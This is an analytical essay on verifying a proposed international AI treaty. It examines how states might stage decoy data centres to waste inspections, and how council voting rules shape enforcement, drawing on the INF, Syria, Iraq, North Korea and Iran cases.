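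This gap would weaken the inspections too. Inspectors may pass on to the Council only information that is "pertinent to the treaty". If they found invoices showing that nobody had meant to use the hall, State A could object that an empty hall broke no rule and that the invoices were therefore not pertinent. The visit would also count towards the limit of 20 inspections a year, even if State A later admitted staging the site.

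The agency has one power that might help. If it cannot rule out prohibited use of AI hardware, the hardware must stay switched off, with inspectors or instruments confirming that it is off. The draft defines AI hardware broadly enough to include power supplies and cooling equipment, so the agency could try to shut down the hall without proving bad faith. State A would reply that this power comes from an article on declared clusters and does not cover an undeclared building.

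Staging creates a more serious problem under the rules on protective actions. Before the staging is exposed, other states could mistake the hall for a large illegal cluster and treat it as the "credible evidence" on which the draft lets them act. Exposed staging would not justify force by itself, because the list of articles whose violation can justify protective action leaves out Article X, which contains the concealment ban.

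Suppose State B bombed the hall. The parties would have agreed in advance not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or retaliate for it. But the Council reviews every such action and can penalise one that was unnecessary. State A would argue that the strike was unnecessary because the building contained no chips. The draft does not specify whether the Council should judge the strike by what State B knew beforehand or by what investigators found afterwards. Nor does it prevent State A from benefiting from a mistake it set out to cause.

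The parties could fix part of this without renegotiating the treaty. Every party must accept an amendment to the main text, so State A could block one. But the Council can approve changes to definitions, including those for Article X, by majority vote. It could adopt SALT II's definition, under which a measure counts as deliberate concealment if its purpose is to hinder verification. State A would probably object that this changed the purpose of the article, which only an amendment can do. That objection would be much harder to make if the original treaty already dealt with simulation.

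### A clause against simulation

Drafters could add an article along these lines:

1. No Party shall build, equip, operate or describe a site, object or record for the purpose of making another Party or the agency believe falsely that restricted activity is, or is not, taking place.
2. When the agency asks what a site is for, the Party concerned shall answer truthfully within five days and provide the records that support its answer.
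3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to decoys that protect real sites from attack, if the Party has told the agency about them in confidence before anyone asks for an inspection.
4. An inspection that finds no restricted activity is not in itself evidence of simulation.
5. If the Council finds that a Party simulated a site, the inspection of that site shall not count towards the annual limit, and the Party shall pay for it.

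Paragraph 1 covers both a decoy and a false compliance display. It depends on purpose because resemblance alone would catch too many innocent people. It would not cover a developer who runs out of money, because he has not simulated anything, or an owner who exaggerates his plans to obtain a subsidy, because he means to deceive a lender or a ministry. State A would claim to be in a similar position, and State B would still need evidence of purpose and government involvement. The clause would only remove State A's defence that staging breaks no rule.

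Paragraph 2 may be easier to enforce. State A would have to give the hall's purpose rather than merely say that it contains no chips, and the agency could compare that answer with outsiders' records. If State A knowingly gave a false answer, it would have violated the treaty even if nobody could establish why it built the hall. But an official may repeat a company's lie in good faith, so the Council should allow a government to correct its answer if it does so promptly and hands over what it has learned.

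Military deception is the hardest case for a rule against staging. Armies have long used dummy tanks and aircraft, and the law of war permits such ruses. A government might have good reason to build dummy data centres, especially under a treaty that allows other states to bomb real ones. A complete ban on decoys would probably drive away the states whose membership matters most. Paragraph 3 therefore follows the logic of the MX plan and allows a state to mislead an attacker as long as the agency can still verify compliance.

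To use the exception, a state would have to trust the agency with a list of its dummies, and a leak would make them useless. It could instead give the agency a sealed list, to be opened only if an inspector asked about one of the sites. If State A registered all its staged sites as military decoys, it would defeat its own purpose, because the agency could then advise the Council not to waste an inspection on them.

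Accusers could abuse the article as well. After an embarrassing inspection, State B would be tempted to claim that State A had staged the site, since that would turn State B's mistake into State A's offence. Paragraph 4 prevents State B from relying on the empty hall alone. State B could also keep complaining that State A's answers were incomplete until it had collected many commercial secrets. To prevent this, the agency should decide which records it needs, keep them confidential, and give State B only its conclusion.

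Some governments would still refuse paragraph 1 because they do not want a foreign council to rule on their intentions. Drafters who have to compromise should give up paragraph 1 before paragraph 2. The duty to answer truthfully in paragraph 2 is easier to defend in public, and a state that plans to stage suspicious activity would have trouble explaining its objection.

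## How divided governments reach a finding, or fail to

Even a clear rule against staging works only if governments are willing to enforce it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 essay in Foreign Affairs. Diplomats were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after a test was detected. A government considering cheating also asks whether it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. If it can, even near-certain detection will not deter it. Iklé had already developed the argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

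Iklé doubted that the reaction to a detected violation would be strong. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, he expected that world opinion would forget quickly and that the injured government would not want to put its other policies at risk. He also thought that merely restoring the military balance that would have existed without the treaty was too weak a response, because the cheat could then reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, he thought, the injured government had to go further and accept higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

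An AI treaty makes Iklé's problem worse. If State B found the hidden cluster and restarted its own AI programme, it would start behind State A and give up the restraint it had joined the treaty to get.

Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only some of a treaty's members. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. The MIRI treaty is based on the belief that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, which should give every member a reason to act. But a government that doubts the danger will see the hidden cluster as a matter between State A and State B.

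### How many governments can block an inspection

Treaties differ in what happens when governments can't agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, or 31, vote to stop it. A government that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps the accuser. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so when both have seats, abstentions or absences by nine of the other 39 members are enough for the inspection to go ahead.

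The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty reverses this. At least 30 of its council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by abstaining. The accuser and the accused again have no vote, and if both have seats, 20 abstentions are enough to block it.

The MIRI draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires eight of the Council's 15 votes to approve an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto, but the text does not bar State A from voting on an inspection of its own territory.

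The draft's quorum rule makes it easier to block an inspection by staying away than by voting no. Two-thirds of the Council, or ten members, must be present for a vote, so if six stay away, the other nine cannot approve an inspection even if they all want one. A patron that could not find seven other governments to vote against an inspection might still find five to miss a meeting. Drafters could close this loophole by letting eight votes approve an inspection regardless of attendance.

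| Text | What the council votes on | Votes needed | Members who can block an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (41 members) | Stopping an inspection | 31 | 31, who must all vote against it |
| Test-ban treaty (51 members) | Approving an inspection | 30 | 22, by abstaining |
| MIRI draft treaty (15 members) | Approving an inspection | 8 | 8 by abstaining, or 6 by staying away |
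| Version by Scher and colleagues (2 members at first) | Approving an inspection | 2 | 1 |

In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block any inspection, including one on its own territory. If State A were one of them, it would not need staged activity to keep inspectors out.

Staging is most likely to make governments unsure, and unsure governments tend to abstain. In a hypothetical vote under the MIRI draft on State B's request for an inspection, four Council members always side with State A, five always side with State B, and six decide case by case. State B needs three of those six. If each of the six is 60% likely to vote yes, independently, State B gets its inspection about 82% of the time. If two inspections that find nothing reduce each one's chance of voting yes to 40%, that falls to about 46%.

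In this example, whether inspections go ahead by default matters far more than the number of seats. If the same council used the chemical convention's rule, an inspection would go ahead unless 12 of its 15 members voted to stop it. State A has four allies, so it would fall two votes short even if all six undecided governments joined it.

A rule that makes inspections easy to get also leaves State B to request the visit alone and take the blame alone if inspectors find nothing. If eight governments approve a visit, they share the embarrassment. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have approved it, so neither could easily use an empty finding against the other.

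Inspection procedures can also help State A. Under the test-ban treaty, no state has to accept two on-site inspections at once, and an inspection can last 60 days and be extended by up to 70 more. A government that baited inspectors into the wrong area could refuse a second inspection until they left. The inspectors can recommend stopping early, but an AI treaty should avoid the one-at-a-time rule, since State A needs only about three weeks. The MIRI draft doesn't contain this rule, but State A could still cause delay by objecting to members of the inspection team.

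The Council must also decide what an inspection has proved. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most decisions of substance need two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes. An accuser can therefore get an inspection with the support of very few governments and then fail to get a finding. In the MIRI draft, a majority is enough both to approve an inspection and to reach a finding.

### The 9M729 missile

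The United States and Russia argued for years about a missile, and no council could rule on the dispute. In July 2014 the US State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty (500 to 5,500 kilometres). It did not name the missile. Russia denied the charge and asked for details. In late 2017 American officials identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was under 500 kilometres.

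The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States and Russia could still meet in a joint commission, but nobody there could outvote Russia. The United States therefore had to persuade its allies one by one while keeping much of its intelligence secret.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had disguised the violation. He said Russia had first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over distances below 500 kilometres. Each set of tests looked permissible on its own. If Coats was right, the tests were a false compliance display, which analysts could recognise only by establishing that both sets used the same missile.

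NATO's members took more than four years after the first public accusation to conclude that Russia was in violation. In July 2018 they said that a violation was the most plausible assessment, and on 4 December they announced their conclusion. Governments outside the alliance were much less interested. On 21 December 2018 the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution in support of the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. The vote was not on who had broken the treaty, so it is only a rough guide to what the 78 abstaining governments believed about the missile.

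On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed the 9M729's launcher and canister to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several of its allies did not attend, arguing that nobody could tell the missile's range from a parked launcher. The display came seven weeks after NATO's finding and did not change it. An earlier display might have been more persuasive to governments that were still undecided.

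The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. President Trump had announced in October 2018, before NATO reached its conclusion, that he would leave, and his officials also complained that China was free to build such missiles, so sceptics could suspect that Washington wanted a reason to go. Russia kept the missile and, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes, announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. Both governments were then free to build what the treaty had banned, an outcome close to Iklé's "tails we're even".

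### Chemical weapons in Syria

Governments reached a finding against Syria despite its powerful ally, Russia, but they had to change which body decided. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team worked with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Six months later the team blamed the Syrian government. Russia rejected the team's conclusions and vetoed every attempt to extend its mandate.

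| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions over earlier chemical attacks | 9 | 3 | Russia and China vetoed it |
| 12 April 2017 | Security Council | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack and demand cooperation | 10 | 2 | Russia vetoed it |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the team's mandate | 11 | 2 | Russia vetoed it |
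| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the mandate, in a new American text | 11 | 2 | Russia vetoed it |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the mandate by 30 days | 12 | 2 | Russia vetoed it |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members' conference | Let the OPCW identify attackers itself | 82 | 24 | Passed |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons | 29 | 3 | Passed |
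| 21 April 2021 | OPCW members' conference | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | Passed |

Syria's accusers, who had not persuaded Russia, took the question to the OPCW, where no government has a veto. The outcome there depended heavily on how votes were counted. The Executive Council needed 28 votes in July 2020, and because nine members abstained, the decision passed with only one vote to spare. In the conference of all the members, abstentions do not count. In April 2021, 34 governments abstained and others did not vote at all, so 87 votes were easily two-thirds of those cast, though fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the decision would have needed 129 votes, and Syria would have kept its rights.

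It took four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack for Syria to receive even a small penalty, the loss of its vote and its right to stand for the Council.

An accused government's patron can also defend it by claiming that the evidence was staged. After a chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, Russia claimed that Syria's opponents had staged the scene and brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to support the claim. In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. For the nearly five years in between, governments that wanted to avoid taking sides could say that the facts were in dispute.

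Under the MIRI draft, State B might not be able to move the dispute to another forum. The draft's conference of all parties considers compliance matters "reported by the Executive Council", so a blocked Council could prevent the dispute from reaching it. Drafters could let a third of the parties bring a dispute directly to the conference, just as the draft already lets a third force consideration of an amendment.

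### What a patron can stop

Andersson Sundén and his colleagues at Uppsala University claim that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. They conclude that verification should not depend on a state being willing to accuse another. They give no figures for the claim about great-power backing, and the cases support it only partly.

Syria looks like the best example. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* recommends an inspection in place of the 2018 air strikes, but nobody requested one. Russia could not have blocked it without the votes of 30 other members of the OPCW's Executive Council. The accusers may have expected Russia to reject whatever inspectors found, which would support the Uppsala claim. But they may also have thought a challenge inspection unnecessary, because an OPCW fact-finding mission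 was already working in Syria with the government's consent.

Protection by powerful allies also doesn't explain why governments didn't use the procedure against states that nobody protected. Muammar Gaddafi hid chemical weapons from the OPCW, though no great power was shielding him from inspectors. Libya's new authorities declared the weapons after his government fell in 2011. Other governments may not have known about them, or may have feared that an inspection would find nothing.

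In 1993, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special nuclear inspection in North Korea, relying partly on other governments' intelligence, and North Korea's alliance with China did not prevent the demand. North Korea refused the inspection, so the case shows only that an agency can make such a demand.

These cases suggest that a patron is better at weakening the response to a finding than at preventing an inspection. State A would benefit most from a patron after inspectors had found the cluster or exposed the staging, when governments were voting on penalties.

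A patron's support has limits, because other governments can vote the patron off an elected council. In November 2023, Russia failed for the first time to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. Under the MIRI draft, however, the five permanent members of the Security Council could never lose their seats.

A patron can also feel cheated if it tells the Council that the empty hall is a failed business and State B then proves that State A staged it. The patron will have misled the Council on State A's behalf. It may still defend State A, but it will probably ask for more proof next time. State A therefore takes a bigger risk by letting its patron vouch for the hall than by asking it to abstain.

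### Whether automatic triggers would help a baiting state

OPCW staff cannot ask to investigate a suspicious site on their own authority, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2021). A member state or one of the governing bodies has to act first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers to avoid this requirement. An AI agency would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and unusual readings would start a challenge inspection without any government having to accuse another.

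As with visits chosen by lot, State A would have no accuser to embarrass and could complain only about the agency's instruments.

But automatic triggers would make it easier for State A to use up inspections. Without them, State A has to convince human analysts in order to bait State B, and those analysts can compare a site with everything else they know. A fixed rule reacts the same way every time, and State A would know roughly what the rule was because governments had negotiated it.

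Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency monitors 3,000 large buildings in State A, and each year 1% of them produce a false alarm for innocent reasons. Those 30 alarms would already exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections. If the hidden cluster also sets off an alarm and inspectors choose among the 31 at random, they have about a 65% chance of visiting the cluster that year. Ten staged alarms would reduce this to about 49%. Even without staging, the visit could easily come after the training run had ended.

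False alarms from baiting could do the agency more lasting damage by discrediting its alarm system instead of State B. After a year of false alarms, governments would want a less sensitive rule, and a majority of the Council could probably adopt one as a technical change. The new rule might miss the cluster entirely.

The agency could reduce these risks by looking into an alarm before sending inspectors. It could request the owner's records and look for a second sign of AI work, then send inspectors only if that sign came from a source outside State A's control, such as another country's export records. The Council could keep the power to stop a visit, but only by 12 votes out of 15.

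These checks take time, and they give agency staff some of the discretion that automatic triggers were supposed to remove. Even so, governments would accept staff discretion more readily than a vote, because staff would apply the same procedure to every country and governments would settle the rule before they knew whose site it would flag. But no trigger can produce a finding, so governments would still have to vote on whether State A broke the treaty.

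### When verification is good enough

Governments can also disagree about how much uncertainty they should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban and settled for a treaty that left out underground tests.

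Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, summarises the work of Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification politics. In his account, scientific evidence limits what people can reasonably claim about a monitoring system, but political actors decide whether the system is "adequate", and opponents of a treaty can exploit this. During the nuclear test-ban debates, some opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, depending on geology, construction and whether anything leaked. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what a cheating state would suffer if caught.

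Staged activity would give the treaty's opponents in State B a similar argument. If inspectors found an empty hall and could not explain it, opponents would say the treaty wastes money and provokes rivals. If investigators later proved that State A had staged the hall, they could say inspectors are easy to fool. Either result could support a campaign to leave the treaty, so exposing the deception would not necessarily unite State B's politicians.

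Some of that criticism would be fair, because a treaty would have failed at its main task if its inspectors repeatedly visited staged sites while a training run finished elsewhere. Daley accepts that some technical objections expose real defects, while others are attempts to defeat an agreement by demanding the impossible. It would be hard to tell the two apart during a scandal.

More inspections may not settle the argument. Daley describes a loop in which a government restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and critics in the other country use those doubts to demand more access. Those demands make the first government fear spying even more. State A could add to this loop by citing its empty halls as proof that State B's inspectors come to look at other things.

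Daley proposes testing the monitoring system before the two sides become committed to their positions. Experts from both sides would agree on the kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who paid for the tests, and publish how uncertain the results are. He doesn't discuss staged sites, but the approach would suit them well. If the parties had agreed that a good system would send inspectors to, say, three innocent or staged sites for every real one, they would already have accepted that some inspections would find nothing. Opponents could still object, but they would have to show that the system was doing worse than everyone had been told.

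Daley warns that joint testing needs trust. The international scientists who prepared the test-ban treaty's monitoring system worked for two decades, which is far too long for AI. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences will follow. This would help most with undecided governments, because they would be applying a decision they had already made rather than choosing between State A and State B.

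### Divisions that staging creates and divisions it only uses

Governments are divided before the first inspection. Fitting out an empty hall to look suspicious cannot win State A a patron, make a distant government care about AI, or make a trading partner depend on State A. Staging only gives governments a more respectable reason for votes they already wanted to cast, and it does the same for politicians in State B who opposed the treaty from the start.

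Staging can make governments that had no fixed view doubt State B's judgement. It can also start a dispute about where inspectors should go next, even between allies who agree that State A is probably cheating. Inside State B, it can set an intelligence service that wants to keep pressing the case against a foreign ministry that has just apologised. These divisions depend on what people believe about the site, so proof of staging could undo them. It would have much less effect on divisions that existed before the staging.

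Before requesting an inspection, State B should count the Council members who would vote the same way whatever inspectors found. If eight would always approve a visit, and they and at least two others could be relied on to attend, staging could waste inspections but could not block them. If eight would always refuse, State A would have little need to stage anything to sway the Council. Staging affects the vote most when neither side has eight certain votes and a few undecided governments will decide the result. State B should share its best evidence with those governments before the visit, because they could start to doubt it if inspectors find an empty hall.

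## What follows exposure: stricter inspection or the end of access

If the Council finds that State A staged the empty hall, State B will want inspectors to have wider powers. The main evidence that they would get them is Iraq after 1991, where the UN Security Council gave inspectors more authority after they discovered hidden weapons programmes. But Iraq had just lost a war and needed the Security Council's permission to sell its oil. North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 were in neither position when the IAEA accused them of holding things back, and inspectors ended up with less access than before.

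### What inspectors could do in Iraq

In April 1991, weeks after the Gulf War, the Security Council passed resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and it could not freely export oil until it had done so. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took on the rest. The Council imposed these terms because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost, before anyone had caught it deceiving an inspector under the new rules.

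Iraq declared some missiles and chemical weapons and hid the rest, along with its nuclear and biological weapons programmes. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report on the weapons search after the American invasion, explains how Iraqi officials hid material. UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, often named a site 24 hours before a visit, so the Iraqis could move material out and bring it back after the inspectors left. The MIRI draft treaty allows a similar delay, though the treaty's officials could watch the exits.

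Within weeks of the first inspections, Iraq was turning teams away from places known to contain weapons material. Duelfer (2010), an American who later became UNSCOM's deputy head and then led the Iraq Survey Group, recalls that the Security Council held emergency meetings but could agree only to send senior officials.

In August the Council went further with resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's "flagrant violation", demanded a complete account of its programmes and "immediate, unconditional, and unrestricted access", and gave inspectors the right to fly over the whole country. But when a team found nuclear weapons documents in Baghdad in September, Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers. In October the Council approved plans for permanent monitoring, which Iraq refused to accept until November 1993. Exposure gave inspectors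 new legal rights within about two months, but they could use them only when Iraq feared the consequences of refusing.

The episode closest to staging began on 9 August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. In July, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them in weapons. Afraid of what Kamel would reveal, the government withdrew that declaration and admitted to a much larger programme.

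Iraq also had truckloads of hidden documents to explain. Security officers burned about a quarter of them before someone thought of blaming Kamel. A convoy then took the rest to his chicken farm at night. About an hour before UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, was due to leave Baghdad, the president's office invited him to see them. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, which suggested that someone had thrown dirt on them to make it look as if they had been there for years. The government's explanations soon lost credibility.

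According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, UNSCOM concluded that the highest levels of the government were running the concealment. It therefore began to search places connected with senior leaders, and to look more for documents than for weapons. In 1996 it also had Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, destroyed. This is the best evidence in the Iraqi case that exposed staging backfires. But the documents were genuine, and together with Kamel's disclosures they would have led to tougher inspections even if Iraq had simply handed them over, so nobody can say how much the fake dust added.

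Two discoveries in Iraq in 1998 led instead to inspectors losing access. American laboratories found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, although French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. In July an inspector found an air force document about chemical bombs used in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq suspended cooperation in August and stopped all of UNSCOM's work in October. It agreed to resume cooperation in November under the threat of air strikes, but the inspectors left in December, hours before American and British bombing began, and none returned for almost four years.

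| Date | What had recently come to light | Iraq's situation | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1991 | Hidden nuclear equipment | Defeated and under full sanctions | Wider rights, which Iraq partly resisted |
| August 1995 | Kamel's disclosures and the planted documents | Close to bankruptcy | More disclosures and tougher searches |
| August to December 1998 | VX traces and the air force document | Growing oil income and little hope of an end to sanctions | Iraq ended cooperation |
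| November 2002 | No comparable new discovery | Threatened with invasion | Inspectors returned with access to every site |

The pressure on Iraq explains these changes better than exposure does. From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other supplies, and the programme's revenue rose from $4.2 billion in 1997 to almost $18 billion in 2000. Iraq steered contracts to companies from countries that might help it in the Security Council, and nearly a third went to Russian firms. By 1998 Iraq was better able to withstand the consequences of defying the inspectors.

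In 2002 the threat of invasion brought inspectors back to Iraq. Jessica Mathews and Charles Boyd had called for a "credible threat of force" to make Iraq comply in a New York Times article that September. Inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between late November and mid-March. Iraq began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but the United States still invaded.

### The cheater's dilemma

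By then Iraq was telling the truth about its main stocks of banned weapons, but hardly anyone in Washington believed it. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how any new admission by Iraq's leaders showed that their earlier declarations had been false, which made other governments less willing to lift sanctions. The sanctions also stayed in place if the leaders kept up their denials.

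Saddam had made Iraq's position worse in July 1991 by ordering officials to destroy many of the undeclared weapons in secret. They did not document what they destroyed, so Iraq later had no good way to prove that the weapons were gone. One of his advisers thought the decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait had.

Officials also kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer. Subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it.

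*The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) gives two examples of innocent behaviour that looked guilty. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the Security Council recordings of intercepted Iraqi orders to clean up a site before an inspection. Iraqi records later showed that the officials were worried about traces left by a programme that had ended long before. Iraq also tried to keep inspectors away from its Special Security Organisation, which had hidden weapons in 1991 but mainly existed to prevent coups. Saddam had good reason to keep the inspectors out, because American intelligence had penetrated their teams while the US government was trying to remove him.

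In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Reid Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer's account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that a threat works only if its target believes that compliance will stop the punishment, and that the United States never convinced Iraq of this. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complains that he has given up everything and the Americans have not offered even a piece of bread in return. He was exaggerating, since Iraq was still hiding a great deal. But later in the decade the US government made it known that sanctions would stay as long as he was in power, so he then had little to gain from cooperating. He asked his ministers whether they wanted "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

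After exposure, State A could be unable to prove that it had returned to compliance. If it gave up the hidden cluster and deleted the model, inspectors could count the chips, but nobody could prove that no copy of the model survived. State B would have good reason to doubt State A's word, but if it therefore kept every penalty in place, State A would gain nothing by telling the truth. The loss of trust would hurt State A for years, and it would also leave State B unable to tell whether the cheating had stopped.

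### Whether Iraq was bluffing

A popular explanation is that Saddam deliberately left some doubt about his weapons so that Iran would not attack. This would make Iraq similar to the baiting state, because it would have benefited from a false suspicion. *Regime Strategic Intent* supports this explanation, saying that Saddam saw a need to bluff and believed the UN's inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate. Duelfer told the US Senate much the same, and RFE/RL reported his finding that until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether Iraq had the weapons.

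The evidence comes mostly from interviews with prisoners, some of whom were trying to avoid prosecution. Even the prisoners could not describe an explicit plan. Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy, and a former minister said Saddam had never talked openly about bluffing.

However, Helfont reports that scholars have found no sign of a deliberate bluff in millions of pages of captured Iraqi government records. The Iraqi general who called the strategy "deterrence by doubt" later said that Western media reports had influenced him. In the late 1990s, Saddam privately told his leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Pauly also found no new evidence of a bluff, and thinks Iraqi officials held back because they feared that an admission would bring more punishment.

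The records are better evidence than the interviews because Saddam was not talking to American interrogators when he made the recordings. He confided in few people, so he could have had a private motive that the records don't show. But they make it unsafe to cite Iraq as a state that deliberately cultivated suspicion and suffered for it.

Iran is a better example, because it advertised its progress. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that until about April 2024 Iran's leaders probably saw their ability to build a bomb quickly as an advantage in the regional war, and took visible steps to improve it. The programme eventually made Iran less secure. But Iran's enrichment plants were real, so its experience shows the danger of displaying a real capability and only suggests what might happen to a state that displayed a fake one.

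Deception alone does not explain the invasion of Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration wanted to remove the threat from Iraqi weapons and terrorist links, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva takes the first view and names suspected nuclear weapons as the main motive. If that view is right, Iraq's record of lying helped cause the war, but if the second is right, the United States might have invaded even a more honest Iraq.

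### North Korea in 1993

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. IAEA chemists analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places near Yongbyon that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste, one of which North Korea had apparently disguised with earth and trees. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

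The treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it says extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In April the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

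The special inspection never took place. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, IAEA inspectors monitored North Korea's frozen plutonium plants, but the country did not have to resolve the earlier questions until much of a new power station had been built. Construction never got that far, and in December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024 that only North Korea and Iraq had ever effectively expelled inspectors.

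North Korea had not recently lost a war, and its artillery could reach Seoul. It blamed its announcement partly on a large American and South Korean military exercise that had just begun. But the IAEA's demand gave it a choice between opening the sites and leaving the treaty. By threatening to leave, it got direct talks with Washington and kept the sites closed.

### Iran in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. For years Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at places it had never declared. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June.

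The attack came one day after the finding, so that day is the only clear evidence of how Iran reacted to the finding alone. Iran announced a new enrichment plant and better centrifuges at an existing one, but it did not expel any inspectors. On 25 June, after 12 days of war, parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president put the law into effect a week later. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the attack. Israel had planned the attack for months, so the finding probably did not cause it, but many Iranians could easily believe that it did.

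Inspectors were already losing access before the war. In 2021, after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, Iran stopped allowing the wider inspections it had accepted under the deal. Much of the loss of access therefore resulted from sanctions and attacks, and only part of it from exposure.

Some inspectors returned to Iran in August 2025 to watch the refuelling of a power reactor, and in September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards fuller inspections. Later that month UN sanctions resumed, and Iran said that the Cairo agreement no longer applied. By mid-November inspectors had visited undamaged facilities about a dozen times but had not visited the bombed enrichment plants. They could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. When the IAEA's board demanded answers on 20 November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

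The attacks did physical damage but left the agency knowing less about the uranium that mattered most. Similarly, a strike on State A's hidden cluster might destroy the chips, but State A could then shut out the inspectors who would have looked for copies of the model.

### Which states would have to accept more inspection

Inspectors gained most in Iraq when three conditions held at once. The Security Council had required Iraq to accept inspections whether or not it consented. Other governments could offer something Iraq badly wanted or threaten something it feared. And the Council's demands contained no exit clause that would let Iraq legally withdraw. Iraq could still refuse in practice, and did in 1998, once it had more money and no longer believed that cooperation would end the sanctions.

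If State A were a major AI power such as the United States or China, none of this would apply. Both can veto a binding Security Council resolution, and neither would submit to a threat of invasion. Either could leave a treaty, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. State A's partners could restrict trade, but that would hurt them too. State A would accept more inspection only if it still wanted the treaty, probably because it feared what State B would build without one.

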